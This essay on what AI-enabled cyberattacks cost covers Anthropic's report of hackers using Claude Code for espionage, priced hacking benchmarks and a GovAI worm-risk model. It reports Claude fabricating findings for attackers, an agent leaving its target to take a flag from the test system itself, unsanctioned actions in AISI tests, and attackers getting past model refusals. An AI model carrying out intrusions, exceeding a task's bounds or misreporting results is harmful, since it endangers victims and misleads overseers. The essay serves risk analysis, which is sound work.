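The hackers succeeded against only a "handful" of the targets. If that means five, the success rate was one in six.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, which included exploring networks, looking for flaws and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and decided when to move from exploring to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. In a shorter account, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

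These decisions took little time. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. In another, Claude worked through a database for two to six hours and the person needed 5 to 20 minutes. If each of the 30 targets had required five ten-minute decisions, the approvals would have taken 25 hours, less than one person's working week.

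Anthropic's estimate of the human share is higher, at 10–20% of total effort. The difference may be the time the hackers spent choosing targets and building the system that directed Claude. But Anthropic could only see what passed through Claude. If the hackers planned the campaign in meetings or wrote software without Claude's help, the human share was larger than it appeared to Anthropic.

An AI's share of the work also differs from the share of human labour it saves, because some of its work may be useless. Claude frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented publicly available information as a secret discovery. The hackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Such errors raise c in the cost formula, since they add tokens and human time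 to each attempt without making success more likely.

No cost figure for the campaign is public. Anthropic's report doesn't say how many tokens the campaign used, how much it cost or how many people were behind it. State of AI's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* claims that the marginal cost of a sophisticated campaign is "collapsing toward the price of tokens", but gives no price. Researchers have measured what AI agents cost to run in hacking tests, which differ from a real campaign against 30 organisations.

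Some evidence suggests that the fixed cost was modest. The hackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, and their own software mainly connected these tools to Claude. They apparently used nothing as expensive as EternalBlue. If AI really saved 80–90% of the human hours on a 10,000-hour operation, people would still have to work 1,000 to 2,000 hours, which would cost roughly $60,000 to $125,000, plus tokens. Nobody knows whether GTG-1002's campaign would have taken people 10,000 hours, and it was probably easier than SolarWinds.

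### Doubts about the disclosure

Many security experts were unimpressed. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces other organisations would need in order to tell whether the same attackers had been in their systems. Murray also wonders how the hackers got Claude Code to work more reliably than it usually does, and suggests that its fabrications may explain the low success rate.

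Others questioned Anthropic's motives. The security researcher Daniel Card called the disclosure "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a worried US senator that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him. Meta competes with Anthropic, so LeCun was not a neutral judge either.

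Anthropic benefits from a report that shows its model as powerful and its staff as able to catch spies. The report's admissions that the model invented results and that most of the break-ins failed are easier to believe, because Anthropic gains much less from them. They also fit what outsiders thought at the time. In Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, published shortly before the disclosure, the security technologist Bruce Schneier described the results of early attempts to have AI break into networks as "not zero, but they're not great". A handful of successes in about 30 attempts seems consistent with that description.

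The 80–90% figure has the weakest support, because only Anthropic has the records. Outside Anthropic, Snorre Fagerland's account of the 2026 campaign against company websites has since supported the general claim that agents can do most of the work of a break-in. But the agents in that campaign benefited from another year of progress, and company websites may be much easier targets than government agencies.

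### Old methods, done faster

CSIS considers the campaign significant but unrepresentative. It thinks AI mostly makes existing methods of attack faster, cheaper and easier to use. The security company CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by AI-using adversaries in 2025 than in 2024, and most of them relied on familiar methods. CSIS finds a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 more typical. A single capable person directed every stage of that breach, using Claude Code and ChatGPT to work much faster and on a larger scale than would otherwise have been possible.

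On this view, mid-level attackers gain the most from AI. Major states could already do what AI helps them do, and beginners often can't tell when a model has made a mistake. Criminal groups and states such as North Korea have enough expertise to check the output but used to lack the staff to work at this speed.

GTG-1002's use of open-source tools fits this view well, but the view is not very reassuring. A lower c brings more organisations within an attacker's reach even if the methods stay the same, and WannaCry showed how much damage an unoriginal attack can do.

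Some of CSIS's claims also look weaker since Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* in September 2026. CSIS had written that autonomous attacks remained largely aspirational and that AI was not producing zero-days at scale. Anthropic now reports that GTG-1002's methods have spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates targeted about fifty organisations, and its AI agents kept looking for software flaws while the group's members were away. One of the group's automated projects produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

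In another of these cases, a lone French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign for a month with stolen API keys, the codes that let software use someone's paid AI account. Token prices hardly matter to an attacker who can steal AI access, because other people pay for the inference.

These cases show that the 2025 campaign was not a one-off, but they don't show how common such attacks are, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and says they are not typical misuse.

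### Labour or skill?

GTG-1002 used Claude mainly to replace labour. Anthropic describes the group as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, so it presumably had skilled hackers already. Claude did the time-consuming searching and sorting, while the hackers supplied the judgement, including noticing when Claude was wrong.

The Claude Code campaign is poor evidence that AI could replace the skills behind SolarWinds. The SolarWinds hackers found an unusual way into thousands of organisations and stayed hidden for months. GTG-1002 used common tools, and Anthropic eventually detected it because of its sustained activity. Claude sped up the group's work, but there is no sign that it made the group harder to detect.

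The September 2026 report describes a Russian group that allows a closer comparison. Anthropic says its findings fit public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the hackers behind SolarWinds. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and used AI at every stage. In its phishing operations, people mainly stepped in to adjust the automated workflows. Hackers this skilled evidently found AI worth using, but Anthropic doesn't say how many people were involved, so we can't calculate how much labour the group saved compared with 2020.

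For smaller groups, AI also seems to have replaced some skill. Finding zero-days used to require rare expertise, but a group that included two undergraduates apparently found several with Claude's help. They were not beginners, since one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. This fits CSIS's point that AI can supply expertise that mid-level attackers lack, as long as they know enough to check its work. Anthropic goes further and claims that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". That may be true of stealing data from poorly defended organisations, but none of its cases involves untrained people carrying out an operation on the scale of SolarWinds.

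## Tests that put a price on AI hacking

Nobody has published what GTG-1002's campaign cost, but several groups have recorded what it cost to run AI agents in hacking tests. Researchers can repeat a test as often as they like, so they can measure both c and p in the cost formula and calculate the cost per success.

### What $50 and $100,000 measure

The best-known comparison comes from a study by the security companies Irregular and Wiz. AI agents completed the study's challenges for under $50 in model costs, while human researchers would typically have cost close to $100,000, according to *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business* (Goldman, 2026).

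Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes ten websites the companies built, each with a flaw modelled on one from a real business, such as an airline or a bank. An agent succeeded if it retrieved a hidden piece of text, called a flag. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all three models solved the same nine challenges.

The $50 is probably the total for the nine solved challenges rather than the price of one. Including failed attempts, six of them cost less than $1 per success and the other three cost $1–10, so one success on each would cost at most $36 in total. The $100,000 also looks like a total. Irregular lists bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws, for eight of the challenges. They add up to $92,300, including $12,000 for the one challenge that every agent failed.

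A bounty is a poor measure of what human work costs. Companies usually pay more for flaws that could do more harm, however long the search took. Bounty hunters also earn nothing from searches that fail, so the bounties they win have to cover that time too, whereas the agents knew that each website had a flaw. An experienced tester solved all ten challenges beforehand, and the hours that took would make a fairer comparison, but Irregular doesn't report them. Suppose the tester took two hours per challenge (an invented figure) at $62.50 an hour, which is the $10,000 monthly wage assumed for the worms. The nine challenges would then have cost $1,125, about 30 times what the agents cost. Using the bounties instead gives a ratio of more than 2,000.

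Agents did worse when they had to choose where to look. When Irregular and Wiz pointed them at the whole domain that hosted the challenges, the agents found fewer flags at 2–2.5 times the cost. In a real investigation of how an intruder had entered a customer's system, an agent worked for an hour without success, while a person found the opening in about five minutes. The agent had started from a few partial results and stuck to them, while the person started fresh, so a better set-up might have helped the agent. Euronews (2025) reports a more favourable result from a live university network, where Stanford's ARTEMIS agent outperformed nine of ten human testers but missed some flaws that people found.

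Both companies sell security services, so they have an interest in making attacks look cheap. Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans* appears on a page that also offers a product demonstration. But both companies also published the agents' failures, and researchers with less commercial interest have found similarly low costs.

In the RAND study *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reused hacking challenges that people had already tried. Those people, who included novices and fairly technical users, almost never solved the harder challenges, even with up to eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. Claude Code, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The person running it used prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge and occasionally dealt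 with a stuck process.

This is better evidence than the bounties because people and agents were given the same tasks. It doesn't show that agents are cheaper than experts, since few of the people were experts. For a novice, though, the relevant comparison is between using an agent and not being able to do the task at all.

### How a 2% success rate can be affordable

A model that fails nearly every time may still be useful to an attacker. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives two examples. In one, a model solved a challenge in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, so a success cost $224. In the other, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success.

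These are averages, and an unlucky attacker pays more. At a success rate of 1.7%, an attacker would need about 175 runs, costing roughly $670, for a 95% chance of at least one success. The averages may also be unreliable. One success in 24 runs gives a rate of about 4.16%, so the second example may rest on a single success. If it does, the true cost could easily be several times higher or lower.

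Irregular limits the measure to attackers who can choose among many targets and try again after failing. A spy who wants one particular ministry's files may get only one attempt before the defenders react, so the spy needs a high p and may not care much about c.

### A simulated attack on a company

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a test that is closer to a whole attack. The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished in 2 of 10. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability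 advancing?* reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3. In July, AISI ran another 122 attempts on two simulated networks and found 19 unsanctioned actions, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

With only ten attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April may have been luck.

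Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of such a run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but gives no price for Mythos Preview. Each success would have cost $283 in April and $142 in May if Mythos Preview's tokens cost the same as the Opus models', or $1,417 and $708 if they cost five times as much. All four figures are somewhat too high if successful runs stopped early.

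A human expert would cost $1,250 for an estimated 20 hours at $62.50 an hour, assuming the expert never fails. In April, Mythos Preview cost between a quarter of that and slightly more than that. By May, it cost roughly between a ninth and a half as much as the expert. Even with these uncertainties, the saving on this long task looks far smaller than on Irregular's short ones.

MindStudio, a software vendor, makes the network attack look cheaper than it is by combining figures from two different tests. It argues that a 30% success rate is no barrier when an attempt costs under two dollars. That cost comes from an AISI result in which GPT-5.5 solved one reverse-engineering challenge, a 12-hour task, for $1.73. The 30% success rate comes from the network attack, where even an Opus run costs about fifty times as much.

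### What more compute buys

An attacker can also raise p by letting each agent work longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let agents solve about another 8% of the tasks. Even with the larger budget, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60.

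Longer runs can raise the cost of each success. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. If every run used its whole budget, a success would take an average of 40 million tokens with short runs and 167 million with long ones. An attacker who will accept any victim should therefore prefer short runs against many targets, while one who needs a particular victim may have to pay for long runs. But a hard task may be impossible below some minimum budget. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success first falls as the budget grows and then rises.

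In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) measured the same trade-off on Cybench, a public set of 39 hacking challenges. They ran each model on the whole set three times, usually with a $2.10 cap per attempt. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% with a $0.80 cap and 86.4% with a $2.10 cap.

The paper's published costs per solved challenge, such as $1.16 for GPT-5.5 and $3.18 for Claude Opus 4.8, seem to be three times too high by the definition used here. The Opus 4.8 runs cost $94.58 in total, but the cap limited one round of 39 attempts to $81.90. The total must therefore cover all three rounds, yet the paper divides it by the average number of challenges solved in one round. Dividing by the successes from all three rounds gives $0.39 for GPT-5.5 and $1.06 for Opus 4.8. For DeepSeek v4 Flash, a success cost $0.34 with the lower cap, but each additional success gained by raising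 the cap cost about $1.53.

Some of the newest models were useless for this work because of refusals. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106. When a model always refuses, p is zero however cheap its tokens are. An attacker has to get past the refusals or use another model, such as DeepSeek v4 Flash, which never refused. One reason for caution about all the Cybench results is that the challenges have been public since 2024, so the models may have seen solutions during training.

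### The price of finding a flaw

These tests mostly measure the cost of attacking a target, but AI can also reduce F by finding flaws before the attack starts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's own searches for flaws. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings.

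The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight". Nobody knew in advance which run would succeed, so the cost of finding that flaw was the cost of the whole search. For someone who would be happy with any of the findings, the cost of each is lower, averaging at most $500 if there were 40.

Finding a flaw is only part of building an attack. The OpenBSD flaw lets an outsider crash a machine but not take control of it. Several hundred runs on the video software FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several flaws, but Carlini and colleagues think the one they describe would be hard to turn into a working exploit. These sums are therefore not comparable with the $100,000 to $10 million that Halstead and Righetti estimate for an elite exploit. They also leave out the wages of the staff who designed the searches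 and the contractors who checked the results.

It is also unclear how much of the success came from the model rather than the money spent on searching. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws in May 2026 than the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned. The cost of finding a flaw therefore depends on who has already searched the code, and it should rise as defenders run the same searches and fix what they find.

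### Cheaper tokens, longer runs

The price of a given level of skill is falling quickly. AISI compared pairs of models on tasks that both models solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later and had similar ability on AISI's short tasks, cost $0.28. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, and GLM-5.2, which came out four months later, cost $6.12. Models can also do more with the same number of tokens. The length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend.

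The cheap models are weaker on long attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 for a full attempt at The Last Ones, but it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already behind the best models when it came out seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 completed about 11 of the 32 steps on average. A cost per success can't be calculated until a model finishes the attack.

DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 are open-weight models, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. Anthropic caught GTG-1002 because the group used Anthropic's service. An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately has no AI provider watching, so only the victims, or whoever owns the computers running the model, can notice the attack.

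Attempts with the best models are getting more expensive because these models can make use of token budgets that earlier ones would have wasted. AISI expects Mythos Preview to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, 40 times the budget AISI sets for its standard short tasks. Each success can still cost less if the model succeeds more often. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits for known Firefox flaws in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 when they repeated the experiment. If both models made the same number of attempts and used the same number of tokens, and Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, each of its exploits would still cost about one-eighteenth as much.

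An attacker with little money can wait several months for the newest AI hacking skills to get cheaper, and one with more money can use them immediately if the provider allows it. Neither trend suggests that cost will keep capable AI attacks rare for long.

### From a test to a real attack

The Last Ones leaves out much of what would add to a real attacker's costs. The agent starts with network access, nobody defends the network, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. Irregular notes that its cost per success excludes building the agent, adapting it to a target and paying people to supervise it. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* says a complete operation can take an expert weeks or months, compared with the 20 hours AISI gives for The Last Ones.

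The table below adds some of these costs to the May result for Mythos Preview, priced at five times Opus, and to the cost of the same work by a human expert. The $50 for getting into each network comes from Snorre Fagerland's account of the 2026 campaign against company websites. The other added costs are invented.

| Running total per success | AI agent | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| The test alone | $708 | $1,250 |
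| Defenders stop half of the attempts that would have succeeded | $1,417 | $2,500 |
| Getting into each network costs $50 | $1,583 | $2,600 |
| A person spends four hours on each AI attempt, choosing the target and checking the agent's work | $2,417 | $2,600 |
| 50 successes share $20,000 of tools and infrastructure | $2,817 | $3,000 |
| Only one success in five yields anything the attacker can use | $14,083 | $15,000 |

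The cost of the AI attack rises about twentyfold, mostly because of defenders and because some victims have nothing worth stealing. Human attackers face the same two problems, so these don't make AI less attractive than people. The four hours of supervision nearly eliminate the saving, since most attempts fail and supervision therefore comes to $833 per success. Without supervision, the final figures would be about $9,900 and $15,000.

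These figures depend on the assumptions used. At Opus prices, the agent's final cost falls to about $8,400, even with supervision. Defenders might also catch agents more often than they catch experts, since AISI's test doesn't reward agents for avoiding detection. The table shows only that a large saving in a test can become a small one in practice, and that the result depends heavily on how much human help an agent needs.

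Time may matter more to attackers than money. If defenders stop half of the attempts, a human expert would need 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, to succeed 50 times. Someone supervising the agents would need about 670 hours, and could be less skilled than the expert if the RAND result holds for longer attacks. Even if the agents save almost no money, they may greatly help an attacker who can't hire an expert at any ordinary wage.

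### Many small targets

An attack can also become large by reaching many victims who each lose only a little. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* attributes the safety of small organisations to "attacker scarcity", meaning that expert hackers are few and have better targets than a software company with 50 employees. Cheap agents would remove that protection, and Goldman concludes that every exposed system becomes worth testing.

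*Failure got cheap*, by lucavauda, describes a 2025 model that it attributes to Carlini and colleagues. In the model, an attacker's gain is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit. When that cost falls sharply, attackers can make money from flaws that affect few people or earn little from each.

If each small victim suffered $10,000 of harm (another invented figure), an attacker would need 100,000 victims to do $1 billion of damage. At Fagerland's estimate of $50 per breach, this would cost $5 million and, with one attempt in twelve succeeding, take 1.2 million attempts. A criminal group might conceivably afford that. At the table's figure of $2,817 per full takeover, the attack would cost about $280 million.

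Nobody has shown that the $50 breaches in Fagerland's account cost the companies anything like $10,000 each, and an attacker who gets into a website often has to do much more to cause serious harm. Full takeovers do more damage, but they cost more and need supervision. Achieving 100,000 takeovers would take 333,000 attempts, and supervising each attempt for four hours would occupy about 670 people for a year. Attacks on this scale seem out of reach for a small group until agents need almost no supervision, and lower token prices won't reduce how much they need.

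The need to make a profit is another limit. A criminal who spends $14,000 for each victim that yields anything will leave most small firms alone. This limit doesn't apply to someone who only wants to cause damage.

The success rate should also fall during such a campaign, since a hundred thousand break-ins would give defenders many chances to recognise a pattern and share a fix. AI also makes some of that work cheaper. Kassianik and colleagues found that Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points in a set of security investigations for less than a dollar per question, although the questions were public and some models could answer many of them without looking at the evidence. Small firms are the least likely to have anyone running such investigations, so they would depend on their software suppliers and hosting companies to run them.

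The argument gives small organisations good reason to worry, but it is much less convincing as an explanation of how damage could reach a billion dollars. That would take a campaign a thousand times larger than the one Fagerland observed, with real losses at most of the victims.

Such a campaign also seems unlikely to happen by mistake, because agents would have to make over a million attempts without anyone stopping them. A small intrusion could more easily happen by accident. During the Irregular and Wiz tests, one agent gave up on its target, explored the test system itself and took the flag from a database that a configuration error had left open. Runs on the harder challenges in that study cost about $2, so a spending limit that might stop a million attempts would not keep a single run from ending up in the wrong system.

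## GovAI's estimate of AI-enabled worms

AI agents that break into organisations one at a time need tokens, and usually some supervision, for every attempt. An attacker who used AI only to build a worm would need neither once the worm was finished, because it would spread by itself. Halstead and Righetti's study for GovAI estimates how much danger this use of AI adds. They consider worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many machines, as WannaCry and NotPetya did, and count only economic damage. They chose worms partly because a single skill seems to hold attackers back, whereas espionage and attacks on infrastructure such as power grids require many skills.

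### The elite exploit

That skill is developing elite exploits. Halstead and Righetti count an exploit as elite only if it works without the user doing anything, even visiting a website. It must also let the attacker remotely run any program with at least administrator privileges, and it must work on more than 10 million systems.

These features suit worms. If people have to click on something, a worm spreads more slowly and defenders have time to warn them. Administrator privileges often give a worm access to backups as well as ordinary files, which makes recovery harder.

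Halstead and Righetti argue that developing an elite exploit is harder than all the other work on such a worm combined. Their best evidence is that the only two comparable worms since 2009 followed the 2017 leak of the NSA's exploits. Exploit prices also support their argument. There may be 10,000 to 100,000 professional hackers who work alone, and if they could make elite exploits, the supply would be large and prices would collapse.

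Elite exploits are also rare in real attacks. Halstead and Righetti used Claude Opus 4.8 to sort through 287 zero-days that attackers had used since 2020. The model identified four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and five from 2025. States and spyware companies developed most of them, and a prize-winning security researcher's team found the flaws behind one. Nobody has independently checked this analysis, and it cannot include exploits that are still secret.

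An elite exploit isn't enough by itself, since no lone hacker turned the leaked ones into a worm like WannaCry in time. It may also be unnecessary. Expert reviewers suggested that a worm could combine several weaker exploits, rely on some action by users, or change its own code to evade defences. Through these routes, which Halstead and Righetti leave out, AI might make a very damaging worm possible before it can produce an elite exploit.

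### What such an exploit costs

Halstead and Righetti think developing an elite exploit without AI costs $100,000 to $1 million, mostly in wages. Buying one usually costs more. Software companies pay bounties of $100,000 to $1 million for similar exploits that work on a single device or system. Brokers who resell to governments pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, or up to $9 million according to the study's appendix. Spyware companies charge governments $100,000 to $800,000 for each device they infect. Halstead and Righetti think EternalBlue might sell for about $10 million today. Their full range of $100,000 to $10 million therefore runs from the lowest cost of making an elite exploit to the price of buying a very good one.

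These prices are poor guides to cost. Buyers often can't test an exploit before paying, so they offer less than a good one is worth. The Shadow Brokers wanted $560 million for their stolen NSA tools and received bids of about $1,000. Bidders didn't know exactly what they would get, and losing bidders would not have gotten their money back.

A failed competition is better evidence that such exploits are hard to make. In 2016 Google offered a first prize of $200,000 for an exploit that could break into Android phones given only their numbers and email addresses. Nobody submitted a viable entry in six months.

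Prices have also risen. The highest bounty from one broker, Crowdfense, was $3 million in 2019. Better security is probably one reason. EternalBlue alone gave complete control of a machine, while an attacker today would probably need a chain of three or four exploits. Buyers may also be willing to pay more because access to computers has become more valuable.

There is no comparable price for an elite exploit made with AI, because Halstead and Righetti found no AI-developed exploit that met all their conditions. The nearest figures come from the Firefox experiments mentioned earlier. The two exploits from Opus 4.6 cost about $2,000 each. If those from Mythos Preview cost one-eighteenth as much, as estimated there, they cost about $110 each. But the Opus 4.6 exploits worked only in a test version of the browser without some of its usual protections.

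Mythos Preview came closer with an exploit that took full control of machines running the FreeBSD operating system, without any action by a user, but far fewer than 10 million systems run FreeBSD. These results came from expert teams with very large inference budgets, so they are weak evidence of what a moderately skilled hacker would have to spend.

### The risk model

Halstead and Righetti sort attackers into five classes that correspond to RAND's levels. For each class i, they multiply two probabilities:

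pᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ

Capability is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the class could make such a worm within a year. Willingness is the chance that at least one member would release it if able to. They then combine the classes and multiply by the damage:

expected damage = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × damage

The product in the brackets is the chance that no class attacks. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of at least one attack. Adding the five probabilities would double-count years in which two classes attack. In Halstead and Righetti's example, a 20% chance of an attack that does $10 billion of damage gives expected damage of $2 billion a year. That is an average over many years, most of which would have no attack.

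The model covers only the first major attack, because that attack would change the chance of later ones. It might inspire imitators or frighten people into improving their security.

The table shows the authors' median estimates without further progress in AI. The last column multiplies the three before it.

| Class | Estimated number | Can make an elite exploit | Can do the rest of the work | At least one is willing | Chance of an attack in a year |
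|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | 1 million | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Professional hackers working alone | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Teams of ten experienced hackers | 100–1,000 | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 10–50 | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| The most capable states | 5 | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

Together these give a 4.2% chance of an attack per year, or an expected loss of $420 million a year if an attack does $10 billion of damage. The historical rate is higher, at about 13% a year, based on two such worms from 2009 to 2025.

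In this table, the people who can make such a worm rarely want to release one. AI could give the missing skill to people who want to release one but can't make it. Suppose AI raises the chance that lone professionals can make an elite exploit from 0.1% to 25% and changes nothing else. The total chance of an attack rises only to 5.8%, because these hackers still have trouble with the rest of the work. If AI also does the rest for them, the total rises to 25%. If an attack does $10 billion in damage, the expected damage rises by about $160 million a year in the first case and $2 billion a year in the second.

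So the result depends heavily on whether AI can do the easier parts of the job. Halstead and Righetti think a model that can develop elite exploits would probably be good at these too, since both require programming skill. That seems right, and it makes the second case more realistic than the first.

### How much damage a worm could do

A kill switch stopped WannaCry after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers tried to confine it to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate in several ways what worst-case versions of both attacks would have cost in 2017. If WannaCry had kept doubling at the same rate, the damage would have been $6 billion after two more hours and $3.9 trillion after thirteen. If NotPetya had cost every country 0.5% of its GDP, as a minister claimed it cost Ukraine, the total would have been $408 billion.

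GovAI also estimates the cost of replacing 5% of the world's computers, because NotPetya reportedly destroyed that share of Ukraine's. Its figure is $25 billion, but this seems to be an arithmetic mistake, since 100 million computers at $500 each would cost $50 billion.

The largest of these figures are not credible, because no worm keeps doubling at the same rate for long. Damage also doesn't grow in proportion to infections, because a company that has lost 10% of its computers may already have stopped work. In scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's, a worm encrypts tens of millions of computers and causes $85–193 billion in damage. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the worst case in 2017 was around $100 billion.

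For a worm released today, GovAI uses $150 billion as a rough upper bound, because modern security software can detect a machine that suddenly contacts many others. The lower bound is $10 billion in one part of the study and $1 billion in another. This tenfold difference matters because the other figures in the estimate are multiplied by this number.

### The survey

Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with very good records in forecasting tournaments) with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered in July and August 2025. In a second wave that winter, thirteen superforecasters but only four experts answered.

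Respondents first estimated the risk with no further progress in AI. They then estimated it assuming that a study at the end of 2025 had found that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work. For the second estimate, they also assumed that anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards.

At the $10,000 monthly wage assumed earlier, three months of work costs $30,000 plus tokens. If three out of four hackers fail, each success costs at least $120,000, which is within the range for developing an elite exploit without AI. The condition is therefore more about who can pay the price than about lowering it. Many lone hackers could spend three months of their own time on a project, but few could hire a team of experts.

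Under this condition, the median expert's probability of a worm that does at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 rose from about 12% to 41%. The median superforecaster's rose from about 5% to 15%. Estimates of the expected damage from all such worms in 2026 rose from $15 billion to $67 billion among experts and from $10 billion to $33 billion among superforecasters.

The risk model gives a smaller increase. With the authors' or the respondents' estimates of capability and willingness, AI adds roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm, with wide uncertainty.

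### Do the answers fit the record?

The estimates of total damage look too high even before accounting for AI. An expected $10–15 billion a year is equivalent to at least one NotPetya every year. Halstead and Righetti find this implausible and give more weight to their other methods. The estimates may be high partly because they include a few very unlikely disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. If such a disaster cost $3 trillion, that chance alone would add $3 billion a year to the expected damage, although the study's own worst case is far below a trillion dollars.

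The respondents' estimates of attackers' willingness to release such a worm are also hard to reconcile with history. Halstead and Righetti put the chance that at least one team of ten experienced hackers would release one at 4%, while the median expert put it at 60% and the median superforecaster at 90%. For the most capable states, Halstead and Righetti's estimate was 3%, the median expert's was 35% and the median superforecaster's was 5%.

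Putting each group's median answers into the formula gives an annual chance of an attack, without further progress in AI, of 38% for experts, 26% for superforecasters and 4% for Halstead and Righetti. The chance of no attack from 2018 to 2025 would be about 2% at the experts' rate, 9% at the superforecasters' rate and 71% at Halstead and Righetti's rate. Halstead and Righetti know of no such worm that did $1 billion of damage in those years. Median answers combined this way may not match any respondent's view, and the experts' medians come from only four people, but the record fits Halstead and Righetti's lower estimates better.

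Criminals have good reasons to avoid worms. The group behind the Conficker worm of 2008 never used it for a major attack, because it had spread so far that it attracted too much attention. Russia rarely prosecutes its cybercriminals, but it arrested members of the group behind the Colonial Pipeline attack after it caused a diplomatic incident.

In another respect, the model may understate the risk from AI. It treats all members of a class as equally capable, so 25% means a one-in-four chance that they can all make an elite exploit, not that a quarter of them can. Suppose instead that there are 10,000 lone professionals, a quarter can make the exploit with AI, and 8% of those can do the rest. Then 200 people could release a worm. If one hacker in a thousand is willing (an invented figure), there is an 18% chance that at least one of the 200 is, compared with about 2% under the model. Halstead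 and Righetti acknowledge that a separate term for the number of attackers might have been better.

The formula also treats the classes as independent. A leaked exploit or a newly released AI model would help several of them at once, so attacks would probably be clustered into fewer years than the formula implies.

The study's summary gives median forecasts for when AI would meet the survey's condition of 2031 among experts and 2029 among superforecasters, although a later section gives 2032 and 2030. These forecasts predate Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti now call them conservative. They don't think AI has met the condition, because nobody has publicly released a version of Mythos Preview without strong safeguards, but they can't rule out that such a version would meet it.

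### The balance between attack and defence

The model's estimate of the added risk assumes that AI doesn't help defenders. This is false, since defenders can use AI to find and fix the flaws that worms exploit.

Researchers usually define the balance between attack and defence as the amount a defender spends divided by the least an attacker must spend for a given chance of success. Suppose a company spends $1 million and an attacker needs $100,000, so the ratio is 10. If AI cuts the attacker's cost to $50,000, the ratio rises to 20, which means AI has shifted the balance towards attack. Attacks may still become rarer, for example, if only states that don't want to release worms get the cheaper exploits, while defenders remove flaws that more reckless attackers would have used.

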